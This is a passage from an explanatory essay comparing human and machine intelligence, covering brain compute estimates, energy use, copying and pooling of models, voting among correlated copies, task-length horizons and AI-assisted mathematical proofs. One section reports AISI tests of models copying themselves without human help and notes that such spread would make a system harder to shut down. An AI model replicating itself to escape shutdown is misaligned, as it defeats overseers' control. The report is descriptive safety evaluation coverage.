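Another approach is to estimate how many operations per second a computer would need to do what the brain does. The best-known estimate comes from Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* One of his methods assumes that the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and that each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 spikes per second. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each spike, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough, given the right software.

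The table sets this beside some other estimates and the ratings that the chip maker Nvidia gives two of its AI chips.

| Brain estimate or chip | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Estimate from robot vision, in *Artificial Stupidity* | 10^14 |
| Carlsmith's range | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Bostrom's upper estimate, in *Artificial Stupidity* | 10^17 |
| Physical limit for a 20-watt brain, in *Does a label survive the loop?* | 7 × 10^21 |
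| Nvidia H100 chip (2022), with 16-bit numbers | 10^15 |
| Nvidia Rubin chip (2026), with 4-bit numbers | 5 × 10^16 |

Thermodynamics limits how fast a brain can process information. Erasing a bit at body temperature requires at least 3 × 10^−21 joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can't erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. No biological brain is likely to come near this limit.

An H100 can do 100 times as much computing as the brain if the bottom of Carlsmith's range is right, and a hundredth as much if the top is right. Most of the uncertainty is about which details of a neuron's chemistry affect what a person thinks and does, so counting neurons more carefully wouldn't settle the matter. The operations also aren't equivalent, since multiplying two four-bit numbers is much cruder than multiplying two 16-bit ones, and neither is much like what happens at a synapse.

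The uncertainty matters less for a large data centre. A hundred thousand H100s could perform 10^20 operations per second, 1,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range. Unless his range leaves out something important, the biggest AI companies already have far more computing power than one brain.

A language model does about two operations per parameter it uses to produce each token, so a model that uses 100 billion parameters and writes 100 tokens a second needs 2 × 10^13 operations per second. This is near the bottom of the range of estimates for the brain. If the brain does 10^15 operations per second, a model of this size writes fluent essays and working software with a fiftieth as much computing. But the brain spends much of its computing on seeing and moving, so we can't conclude that the model thinks more efficiently.

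### Lawrence's embodiment factor

Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, thinks the most important difference between people and computers is how much they can compute compared with how much they can communicate. In *Living Together: Mind and Machine Intelligence* (2017) he calls this ratio the embodiment factor:

embodiment factor = processing capacity ÷ communication rate

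Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 operations per second and Zheng and Meister's estimate of 10 bits per second imply that a person performs 10^14 operations for every bit they communicate. An H100 also performs 10^15 operations per second, but servers commonly give each one a network connection of 400 billion bits per second, so it performs about 2,500 operations per bit. By this measure, people can communicate far less than computers can, relative to how much they compute.

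Lawrence argues that people have had to compensate for being able to share only a tiny part of their thoughts. A computer can send another computer an exact copy of what it has worked out, but people have to guess what others already know, what they want and how they will interpret a few words. This requires rich models of the world and of one another. Jiang likewise says that a short sentence can convey a great deal because both speakers share a language, a history and a situation. If a colleague says "He's done it again", you may know at once who has done what.

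This plausibly explains why human intelligence is so social, but a high embodiment factor can't be enough on its own. A cow has a large brain and communicates very little, so its embodiment factor may be higher than a person's, yet it doesn't seem to have a richer model of other minds.

The comparison also depends on what counts as communication, because the machine figure includes all the raw data a network cable carries, while the human figure includes only meaningful choices. Measured the same way as a typist, a language model performs 2 × 10^11 operations for each four-bit token, or 5 × 10^10 per bit. The human ratio is then about 2,000 times the model's instead of 40 billion times. Language models also learn mostly from text, the same narrow channel that people use, and to predict it well they have to infer much that the writer left unsaid, so some of Lawrence's argument may apply to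 them too.

### Half a million lines of code in eleven days

Output speed matters to most people only if it shortens a whole task. One example is the translation of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, described how AI agents had translated it from the programming language Zig into Rust. The job covered 535,496 lines of code and took 11 days, with one engineer and about 50 automated workflows. Genewein and colleagues include it among the feats that today's best models can achieve only with large amounts of money and computing.

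That is about 49,000 lines a day. Nobody had a human team do the same job for comparison, so we can only guess how much time was saved. If one programmer could translate and test 500 lines a day, the port would take more than 1,000 working days, or about four years. A team could finish sooner, but would have to spend some time coordinating. The task lengths published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, can't be used to estimate the time saved, because they show how long tasks take people, not how quickly models finish them.

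Writing the code was probably a small part of the work. At ten tokens per line, the finished program comes to about 5.4 million tokens, which a single model writing 100 tokens a second could produce in 15 hours. The agents also had to read the old code, plan, run tests and fix mistakes, so a model that wrote ten times faster would have cut the total time by less than a factor of ten.

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a machine does 90% of a job 100 times faster, and the other 10% takes as long as before, the whole job goes only about nine times faster:

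1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9/100) ≈ 9.2

The port was also an unusually suitable task. The old program defined exactly what the new one should do, and the agents could test whether it did. Designing Bun originally involved deciding what programmers would want, which is much harder to test automatically. Anthropic, which sells AI models for programming, bought Bun in 2025, so the account comes from an interested party. Even so, the result is strong evidence that machines can save a great deal of time on large, well-defined software projects.

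### A 20-watt brain

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single Nvidia H100 chip can draw 700. But a chip can serve many users at once, so energy per task is a fairer comparison than power.

Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, including cooling and idle machines kept ready for heavy demand, but not training. A brain uses the same amount in 43 seconds. By this count, the model uses less energy than the brain on any text question that would take a person longer than 43 seconds. If someone spends 15 minutes writing a reply, their brain uses about 5 watt-hours, roughly 20 times as much as the prompt. The brain would use far less than the prompt for something people do in a second, such as recognising a friend in a photograph.

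The median prompt is a short exchange, but a model that reasons at length or works on software for hours can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy. The human figure is also too low, because a brain needs a body, which uses about 100 watts in total, and office workers usually need heating.

People wouldn't save that energy by handing the work to a machine, though. Cook notes that solving a problem barely increases the brain's energy use. Each extra prompt to a model, however, uses more electricity.

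Training is where the brain has its clearest advantage. The table shows how long a 20-watt brain could run on the same energy.

| Training run | Energy | Running time for one brain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024), from Meta's published chip hours | 21.6 gigawatt-hours | 123,000 years |
| Grok 4 (2025), estimated by Epoch AI | 310 gigawatt-hours | 1.8 million years |

The figure for Llama assumes that every chip ran at its full 700 watts, and it leaves out cooling and the rest of the servers. A human brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first 20 years, so the energy that trained Llama 3.1 could have powered about 6,000 brains for that long.

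However, a company trains a model once and any number of people can then use it, whereas each person has to learn to read separately. If Llama 3.1 answered 100 billion prompts, its training would add about 0.2 watt-hours to each, nearly doubling Google's figure for a single prompt.

Comparisons of this kind go out of date quickly. Genewein and colleagues calculate that better hardware and algorithms reduce the computing cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold each year. Total energy use can still rise, since companies may use the savings to run larger models and longer reasoning.

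### When speed amounts to greater intelligence

Zheng and Meister predict that machines will excel at everything people now do, "simply because their computing power doubles every two years". More computing power alone doesn't guarantee this. Running GPT-2 a million times faster would produce a million times as much text, but no proof that GPT-2 couldn't have written at its normal speed.

Speed does improve the answers when there is a deadline. A driver who takes two seconds to notice a child in the road may notice too late to stop. Zheng and Meister point out that machines can play against people in tournaments of StarCraft, a fast strategy game, only if organisers limit them to a human rate of actions. Without the limit, a program could win by clicking faster, even if its strategy were worse.

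Speed can also help when a thinker can recognise a good answer but can't find one directly. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − 0.99^*n*

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 300 attempts is about 95%. In mathematics or programming, a proof checker or a set of tests can pick out the successful attempt, so a fast model can solve problems it fails on most attempts. The extra attempts are of little use if nobody can tell which one is right, and of no use if the chance of success on each is zero.

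Even when speed helps, the gains may be small. A chess program that considers every legal move has about 30 choices at each turn, so looking one turn further ahead takes 30 times as much work. Making it 1,000 times faster lets it look only about two turns further. Better judgement about which moves to ignore can help more than this extra speed, which is partly why grandmasters could compete with much faster computers for so long.

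A mind that was only faster than a human's would count as what Bostrom calls speed superintelligence, but how much more it could achieve would depend on the problem. An average physicist given a thousand years of thinking time for every year that passed might discover a lot, or might keep making the same mistakes. AI agents from 2024 did something like the latter on RE-Bench, where they lost their early lead over human experts within eight hours.

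## Does the ability to be copied make machines more intelligent?

A company that can't speed up its model can still run more copies of it. Copying a trained model takes minutes, while each surgeon takes more than a decade to train.

"Replication" can refer to three abilities. People can copy a model exactly, and routinely do. Copies can pool what they learn, which is how companies already train large models. A model might copy itself to other computers without human help, but so far models have mostly shown parts of this ability in simplified tests.

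### Mortal and immortal knowledge

Hinton, in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, uses the idea of mortal computation to explain the brain's disadvantage. Manufacturers build digital chips so precisely that the same program gives the same result on any of them. This precision takes a lot of energy, but it keeps the software separate from the hardware, so a model can outlive the computer it runs on. Hinton calls such a model immortal, though deleting every copy would destroy it.

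A machine that learns could do without this separation. Its designers could use cheap, low-power components that all behave slightly differently, and let the machine learn settings that suit its own components. Those settings would be useless in another machine, so what it had learned would be lost when its hardware failed. The brain works in much the same way. The strength of a synapse suits the neurons it connects, and no one else has those neurons, so one person's synapse strengths would be no help to anyone else, and the knowledge they hold is lost when that person dies.

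Mortal computers, whose learned abilities can't be copied to other hardware and are lost when their own hardware fails, may still be worth building because they use so little energy. Ororbia and Friston (2023) treat mortal computation as a possible foundation for brain-like computers.

Genewein and colleagues point out that a digital copy can include the system's memory state, its "lifetime experience", as well as its trained parameters. If an agent has spent a week reading a company's accounts, its owner can save it and start a hundred identical copies that have already read them, whereas a hundred human accountants would each have to do the reading themselves.

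### How copies pool what they learn

Suppose two copies of a model start with the same parameters. One reads legal text and calculates that a certain parameter should rise by 0.04. The other reads chemistry and calculates that the same parameter should fall by 0.01. The training program averages the two changes and raises the parameter by 0.015 in both copies. It does this for every parameter, so the copies stay identical and each has learned from both texts.

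In the simplest form of training, two copies that study different texts and pool their changes get the same result as one copy studying both texts together. A thousand copies that pool their changes are more like one learner who reads a thousand times faster than like a thousand learners. Hinton says this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. But pooling doesn't help a model learn more from each page, so it doesn't remove children's advantage when there is little to read.

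Copies of a model can share what they learn faster than people can teach each other. According to *Hinton*, a listener's notes on a Hinton lecture, copies can share trillions of bits each time they synchronise, while a human sentence carries about 100 bits. A model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each would send 16 trillion bits. A network connection of 400 billion bits per second could carry them in 40 seconds, but a person speaking at 39 bits per second would need about 13,000 years.

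That comparison overstates how much knowledge the copies exchange. A copy that has just read a million tokens, at about four bits each, has taken in roughly four million bits. The changes to its parameters follow from that text, so they can't contain more information than the text, however many bits it takes to write them down. A person could read the same text aloud in about 80 hours.

The greater advantage is that the receiving copy doesn't have to study. A student may need months to learn what is in a textbook, but a copy that receives the parameter changes benefits immediately from what another copy has read. Hinton describes education among mortal computers as getting the younger one to mimic the older one's outputs, which is "a slow and painful process".

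#### Why the copies have to be nearly identical

Averaging works only if each parameter has the same role in both models. For example, suppose two small networks both recognise animals well, but the first unit responds to dogs and the second to cats in one network, and the reverse is true in the other. Averaging their parameters would make both units respond to a mixture of dogs and cats. Even copies of one model can become too different to average if they train separately for long enough.

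Genewein and colleagues likewise limit this kind of sharing to copies of the same model. Models from rival companies have to learn from each other much as people do, with one producing answers and the other training on them. They can also exchange records of what they have done, but Genewein and colleagues warn that these may not be enough to learn how to make decisions. For example, a doctor might prescribe a drug only after seeing a scan. If the record leaves out the scan, a model learning from it might conclude that the drug suits everyone.

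Most copies that the public uses don't pool anything, because their parameters stay fixed.

### Eleven solvers and a vote

Many copies can also work on the same problem and vote on the answer. Whether this helps depends on how often they make the same mistakes. Suppose eleven solvers answer questions that have two possible answers, and each solver is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least six are right is:

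Σ C(11, *k*) × 0.7^*k* × 0.3^(11 − *k*), summed from *k* = 6 to 11, ≈ 0.92

C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* solvers are right. If the eleven solvers make mistakes independently, the vote raises accuracy from 70% to about 92%. If they always make the same mistakes, accuracy stays at 70%. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) likewise proves that, for very large groups, the vote's error rate approaches zero as the correlation between errors approaches zero, but voting doesn't help if the errors are perfectly correlated.

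Copies of a language model usually fall between these extremes. The software picks each token partly at random, so copies can answer the same question differently, but the same questions are hard for all of them. Suppose each copy is right 90% of the time on seven questions out of ten, and 23% of the time on the other three. Its average accuracy is still about 70%. The table shows the results for eleven solvers in each case.

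| How the errors are related | One solver | Majority vote | At least one solver is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 70% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| The same questions are hard for all | 70% | 71% | 98% |
| Always the same mistakes | 70% | 70% | 70% |

In the middle case, voting makes the group more accurate than a single copy on questions the copies usually get right, and less accurate on the others. At least one copy nearly always has the right answer, so the group could still do very well if it could check answers, for example with a proof checker.

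Statisticians often describe this overlap by calculating how many independent voters a group is worth:

effective voters = *N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*)

*N* is the number of voters and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, gives an example in which eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 count as 2.6 votes. At that correlation, a million attempts would count as only 3.3. The study tried to make the errors less alike by telling each attempt to use a different strategy, such as working backwards, but concluded that this idea was wrong.

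### How alike language models' errors are

*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 13 open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters, each in groups of up to 30 copies. The table shows the averages.

| Test | One copy is right | At least one of 30 is right |
|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 34.3% | 54.4% |
| The same, with larger numbers | 18.0% | 28.9% |
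| Competition mathematics | 29.7% | 47.1% |
| Hard knowledge questions | 52.4% | 67.7% |
| Science questions | 83.1% | 88.4% |

Voting captured almost none of this potential gain. The copies did much better when they could see each other's answers and revise their own. On school arithmetic, the score for five copies rose from 34.1% to 61.9%. But the improvement was nearly the same with one other copy as with 29. The models had to answer before explaining, so much of the gain probably came from getting a chance to reason before revising. This also explains the low starting scores, and the results may not apply to large models that reason at length before they answer.

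Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested more directly whether copies benefit from each other's arguments. They showed some copies the other copies' answers, some only their own earlier answer, and others answers to unrelated questions. On arithmetic problems, the copies that saw irrelevant answers improved about as much as those that rechecked their own. Discussion also made the copies' answers less varied. Without discussion, thirty copies gave about as many different answers as six independent solvers, but after discussion they gave only as many as the equivalent of 1.8 solvers. On hard multiple-choice questions, the answers of thirty copies that debated were no more varied than those of one copy.

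On some tasks, combining the answers of many people can help more than combining the answers of many copies of a model. In 1907 Francis Galton found that the median guess of a crowd at a fair was within 0.8% of the weight of an ox, because guesses that were too high cancelled out guesses that were too low. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested whether copies of a model show the same effect when making rough numerical estimates, such as how many piano tuners work in a city. Averaging the answers of 30 copies reduced the error by only about 6%, because copies of the same model tended to be wrong in the same direction.

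#### Mixing different models

Using several companies' models helps less than one might expect, because the models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one public ranking with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the models.

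The researchers then simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of this is reasonable because weak applicants should do badly everywhere, but applicants whom the models misjudge also have few other chances.

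More recent tests have found similar overlap. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which one. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that 30 numerical estimates from different small models were worth about 1.65 independent ones. *Hidden Clones* (2026) points out that a large family of closely related models may be worth about one independent vote but still get one vote per member.

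Variety still has some benefit. On the estimation problems, Fortuna and Bertalanič found that a mixed team of five models did better than any of its members. On questions with a single right answer, mixed teams beat their average member but not their best one.

People share mistakes too. Many people think that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and a crowd of them could easily outvote the few who know it is Canberra. These studies of models didn't give the same questions to groups of people, so they don't show whether models' errors overlap more than people's do.

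### When a group of agents beats one

When work can be divided, splitting it among copies is more useful than having them vote. A thousand copies can read a thousand reports in the time one copy reads one. Copies save much less time when each step depends on the one before, as Amdahl's law predicts. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of one to five agents sets of 20 small programming tasks. When 18 of the tasks were independent, bigger teams usually finished sooner, though on average they fell short of the theoretical limit. When 16 of the tasks depended on each other, extra agents saved almost no time.

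More agents use more computing, so Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gave single agents and groups the same total amount. Across 260 combinations of model, task and type of group, the groups did from 80.8% better than a single agent to 70% worse. These percentages are relative, so an 80% improvement could mean going from 30% success to 54%.

The best result was in financial analysis, where a coordinating agent could split up the work and check it. The worst was in planning a sequence of steps in a game, where every kind of group did worse than one agent. Each member had only part of the computing budget and had to use some of it for messages. Groups also tended to do worse when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The researchers' formula explained only a little over a third of the variation in results, so the 45%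 figure is a rough guide.

Groups can also fail to make use of their best member. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams of models did 6.3% to 41.1% worse than their expert, even when told who the expert was. They tended to compromise between everyone's views, and larger teams did worse. But compromising also made it harder for a malicious member to mislead them.

These results are mostly about how to organise a group. An owner who can afford more computing can often get more done by adding copies, if there are enough separate jobs or a way to recognise good work. Copying makes the same ability more widely available, which can be very valuable, but it doesn't make each copy more capable.

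### Copying without human help

A model doesn't need any special ability for people to copy it, but copying itself without help would be an achievement of its own. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, tracks the abilities self-copying would require. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that success rates on its self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

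AISI says these improvements occurred only in controlled, simplified environments. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute judged models "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions" and had no evidence yet that any had tried to replicate spontaneously. A model that succeeds at 60% of component tasks may also be much less likely to complete the whole process. If the process had five stages and the model had an independent 60% chance at each, it would complete all five only about 8% of the time.

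That judgement may already be out of date, since it describes the models of 2025. By October 2026, an Otago Daily Times headline, *Anthropic warns AI models may soon self-replicate*, suggested more concern, though it was still a forecast.

Unaided replication is a bad measure of intelligence, though it matters for safety because a system that can spread is harder to shut down. In ideal conditions, a bacterium such as *E. coli* can divide every 20 minutes, so one cell could have about a billion descendants after ten hours. The Morris worm, a fairly simple program, spread to thousands of computers in 1988. Mules are more intelligent than bacteria, but they usually can't reproduce.

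Success on AISI's tests is still some evidence of a language model's capability. A model that had to work out each step for itself would need to plan and solve problems, whereas a bacterium inherits the machinery for dividing and the worm follows instructions its programmer wrote in advance. Those planning and problem-solving abilities would be just as impressive if the model used them for another task.

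### One mind or many

A company that runs a thousand copies of a model, all with the same parameters, can serve a thousand customers at once. But if the copies' errors have a correlation of 0.3, their answers are equivalent to about three independent opinions, so asking all thousand for a second opinion on a diagnosis may be hardly better than asking one.

The copies also become less alike as they work. Two copies that spend a month on different projects will have different notes, and each may know things the other needs to ask about, like colleagues with identical educations. People have no close equivalent, since even identical twins have to learn everything separately. If the copies instead keep pooling their parameter changes, they are better thought of as one learner working in many places.

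The most natural comparison is between one copy and one person, or between a thousand cooperating copies and an organisation of similar size or cost. Comparing a thousand copies with one person may still be useful to an employer who could pay for either. But if the copies do better, part of the reason may be that there are more of them, just as a thousand people would do better than one.

Deciding how to count the knowledge in a single model is harder. If we credit people with what they have learned from others, we should do the same for the model. A mathematician, for example, would get very little done without notation and theorems that took centuries to develop. This weakens the argument that, because millions of people wrote the text a model learned from, it should be compared with humanity rather than with any individual.

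Matching humanity as a whole is a much harder test for machines. Eight billion people have had different lives and know many things that nobody has written down. They also seem to produce more varied ideas than models do. Kim, Garg and colleagues cite a finding by Wenger and Kenett that different models' responses to creative tasks resembled each other much more than people's did. Responses from a thousand copies of one model would probably vary even less.

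Humanity's abilities also keep growing, because each generation builds on what earlier ones worked out. Genewein and colleagues think that advanced AI systems could eventually develop their own culture much faster, since they could share experience directly instead of compressing it into words. For now, the copies in public use mostly have to write down what they find out in order to pass it on, as people do.

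## On which tasks do machines now outperform people, and on which do they not?

By late 2026 the best models could help prove a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for 167 years. They were much less reliable at research with no clear right answer, and robots were still far worse than people at housework.

### Mathematics

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the test saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

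The nearest human comparison comes from easier problems in the same benchmark. In 2025 Epoch gave eight teams of mathematicians and students four and a half hours on a selection of them. The average team solved about 19%, and the eight teams combined solved about 35%. So Astra can solve nearly all of a set of problems that specialists thought very hard, but these results don't show how a specialist with several weeks would have done on the same set.

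Open problems are a stricter test because their answers cannot have been in a model's training data. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. If each group answers one problem, the success rate is about 9%. Few mathematicians solve even one long-standing problem in a career. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time.

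About 42% of OpenAI's main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The rest depend on human readers, who have hardly begun checking them. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error invalidated the argument in one and the other two relied on it. It also revised 14 others. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports.

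Experts haven't read most of the 722 papers, so the three withdrawals can't be used as an error rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

A Lean proof can also mislead if the theorem it proves isn't the one people care about. If someone accidentally defined "prime" to include every odd number, Lean would accept a proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the proof would be worthless. A milder mismatch affected OpenAI's September solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about equations for moving fluids. Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his team found that the Lean code didn't match the accompanying paper. He thinks the code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach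 to mathematics does not add up*.

#### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about how far the prime numbers stray from a formula that estimates how many there are. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, gives the example of the primes below a million. The formula estimates 78,627 of them, and there are 78,498, so it is wrong by 129. If the hypothesis is true, then for every *x* above about 2,657:

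error < √*x* × ln *x* ÷ 8π

For a million, this limit is about 550. Bernhard Riemann expressed the idea in 1859 in terms of the zeta function, a formula closely related to the primes. He proposed that every input for which the function equals zero has a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from some easily described exceptions. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts claims a weaker result, that no such input has a real part above 7/8. This would allow the error to grow roughly like *x*^(7/8) instead of the square root of *x*.

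On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the full hypothesis. He had developed the proof with an internal version of Claude. A day later the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain Lean and its main mathematical library, certified that the statement and the proof were correct.

Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one team used several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. The team also ran the checks on an inert copy, in case the original files contained malicious code. Another team shortened the proof to about 76,000 lines and said it was correct, according to Datta. Few human proofs have had their logic checked so thoroughly.

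It is less clear how much of the achievement belongs to the machine. By Alpöge's account, he directed the project toward a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge is also an accomplished mathematician. He won the prize for America's top young mathematical researcher and said after graduating in 2014 that his dream was to solve the Riemann hypothesis, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, but he hadn't done so without Claude. In August, Anthropic had asked Claude to settle the hypothesis, and it could not, though the attempt led to a partial result. Anthropic may have used a weaker version of Claude, so the two attempts don't show how much Alpöge's guidance contributed.

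People may also have found a proof without AI. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Stanford's Ravi Vakil announced a 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, written without AI, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Masullo says the draft is incomplete. If mathematicians can fill the gaps, the hypothesis will no longer be an example of something people could prove only with a machine's help, although the proof found with AI will still have come first.

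No one yet understands the machine's proof. Buzzard, who helped to verify it, says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that mathematicians know it is correct but "we just don't know what the proof is". Mathematicians want concepts that explain why a statement is true, and James Maynard of Oxford says it is too early to tell whether this proof contains new concepts. Eugenia Cheng, in The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, compares the proof to reaching the top of Everest by helicopter, which is a feat of engineering rather than mountaineering.

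Cheng's comparison is fair if mathematics means the human activity of coming to understand something. But people wanted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis partly because hundreds of other results assume it is true, and those results are now established whether or not anyone understands the proof.

The table gives the state of the main claims in late November and early December 2026.

| Claim | State of verification |
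|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (GPT-6 Astra) | Final answers checked against known ones |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | Lean proofs for about 42% of main results; three manuscripts withdrawn |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude) | Statement and proof certified in Lean; not yet understood |
| Generalised Riemann hypothesis, for a wider family of functions (Alpöge and Claude) | Claimed, but not covered by the joint certificate |
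| Existence of Yang-Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics (OpenAI) | 1,147-page proof, unpublished while five physicists decide what to do with it |

### Competitive programming and persuasion

Programming contests have clear rules and very good human opponents. At the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, 139 university teams had five hours to solve 12 problems. The best team solved 11. OpenAI's system, given the same problems and time limit, solved all 12.

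People did better that year at the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo, where finalists spent ten hours improving an approximate solution to a problem too large to solve exactly. The Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak won, and OpenAI's model came second, ahead of the other finalists. Models have improved a great deal since, so his win is weak evidence about who would win now.

Contest problems are short, complete and easy to test automatically, unlike most software work. The translation of Bun suggests that agents can also handle very large projects when the goal is equally clear, though at considerable expense.

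Persuasion can't be checked automatically, but researchers can measure whether people change their minds or behaviour. Early experiments used fairly weak opponents. In a 2025 study by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, 900 people debated online against either another participant or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was more persuasive in 64% of the debates that weren't tied. Without those facts, it had no clear advantage.

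In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI systems against stronger opponents. The systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. The donations are the more convincing result, because people can say they have changed their minds without meaning it.

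Being more persuasive doesn't make a system better informed or more honest. In an earlier experiment by Hackenburg and others, with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, chatbots persuaded people largely by making many factual claims. The methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A human canvasser can't come up with nearly as many claims while talking, so some of the machines' advantage may come from speed and memory rather than a better understanding of the listener.

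### How long a task can a model complete?

METR tests models on software tasks of very different lengths. It records how long skilled people take to complete each task, then fits a curve to the model's success rate as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long skilled people take, at which the model succeeds half the time.

A 50% success rate is too low for most jobs. METR's first estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon, in December 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes, meaning that the model would fail about half the time on tasks that take a person that long. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes.

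A simple model of errors explains why reliability falls as tasks get longer. If a task has *n* steps and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, then:

chance of completing the task = *p*^*n*

A system with a 99% chance of success at each step has an 80% chance of completing 22 steps and a 50% chance of completing 69. The 80% horizon is therefore about 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the ratio is the same for any per-step chance of success close to 1.

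*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) compares this prediction with METR's data. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 had about the predicted ratio, but the ratio was about 0.2 for models from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview and about 0.04 for people. A lower ratio means that success falls more slowly as tasks get longer. The researchers think people's success falls more slowly because they notice mistakes and change their approach, and they conclude that models are still far from human performance.

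That conclusion depends on looking only at the shape of the curve. The people in METR's data had a 50% horizon of about 90 minutes, while Mythos reached about 16 hours. The table shows the success rates that the fitted curves imply.

| Length of task | People | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 80% | 98% |
| 90 minutes | 50% | 87% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 50% |

By these figures, Mythos does better than people at every task length METR can measure. If both curves kept their shape, people would overtake it only on tasks of more than 200 hours, far longer than any in the data. The human ratio is low partly because people failed some short tasks, including a fifth of those that would take a successful person four minutes.

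People are probably better than the table suggests. The task lengths come from people who succeeded, who may have known the subject better than those who failed. Some may also have given up on hard tasks they could have finished, and an employer would choose someone who knew the field. But the data doesn't show that people in general are more reliable than the best models on this kind of work.

METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. In January 2026, only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more. Suppose ten tasks took more than 16 hours, and a model had an even chance of passing each. It could easily pass between three and seven, and each result would change the estimated horizon a lot. If a model passes nearly every task, METR also has to guess the task length at which its success rate would begin to fall.

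All these tasks are also ones that METR can score. A 16-hour horizon in software doesn't mean that a model can do two days of a teacher's or a manager's work.

### Computer use, research and housework

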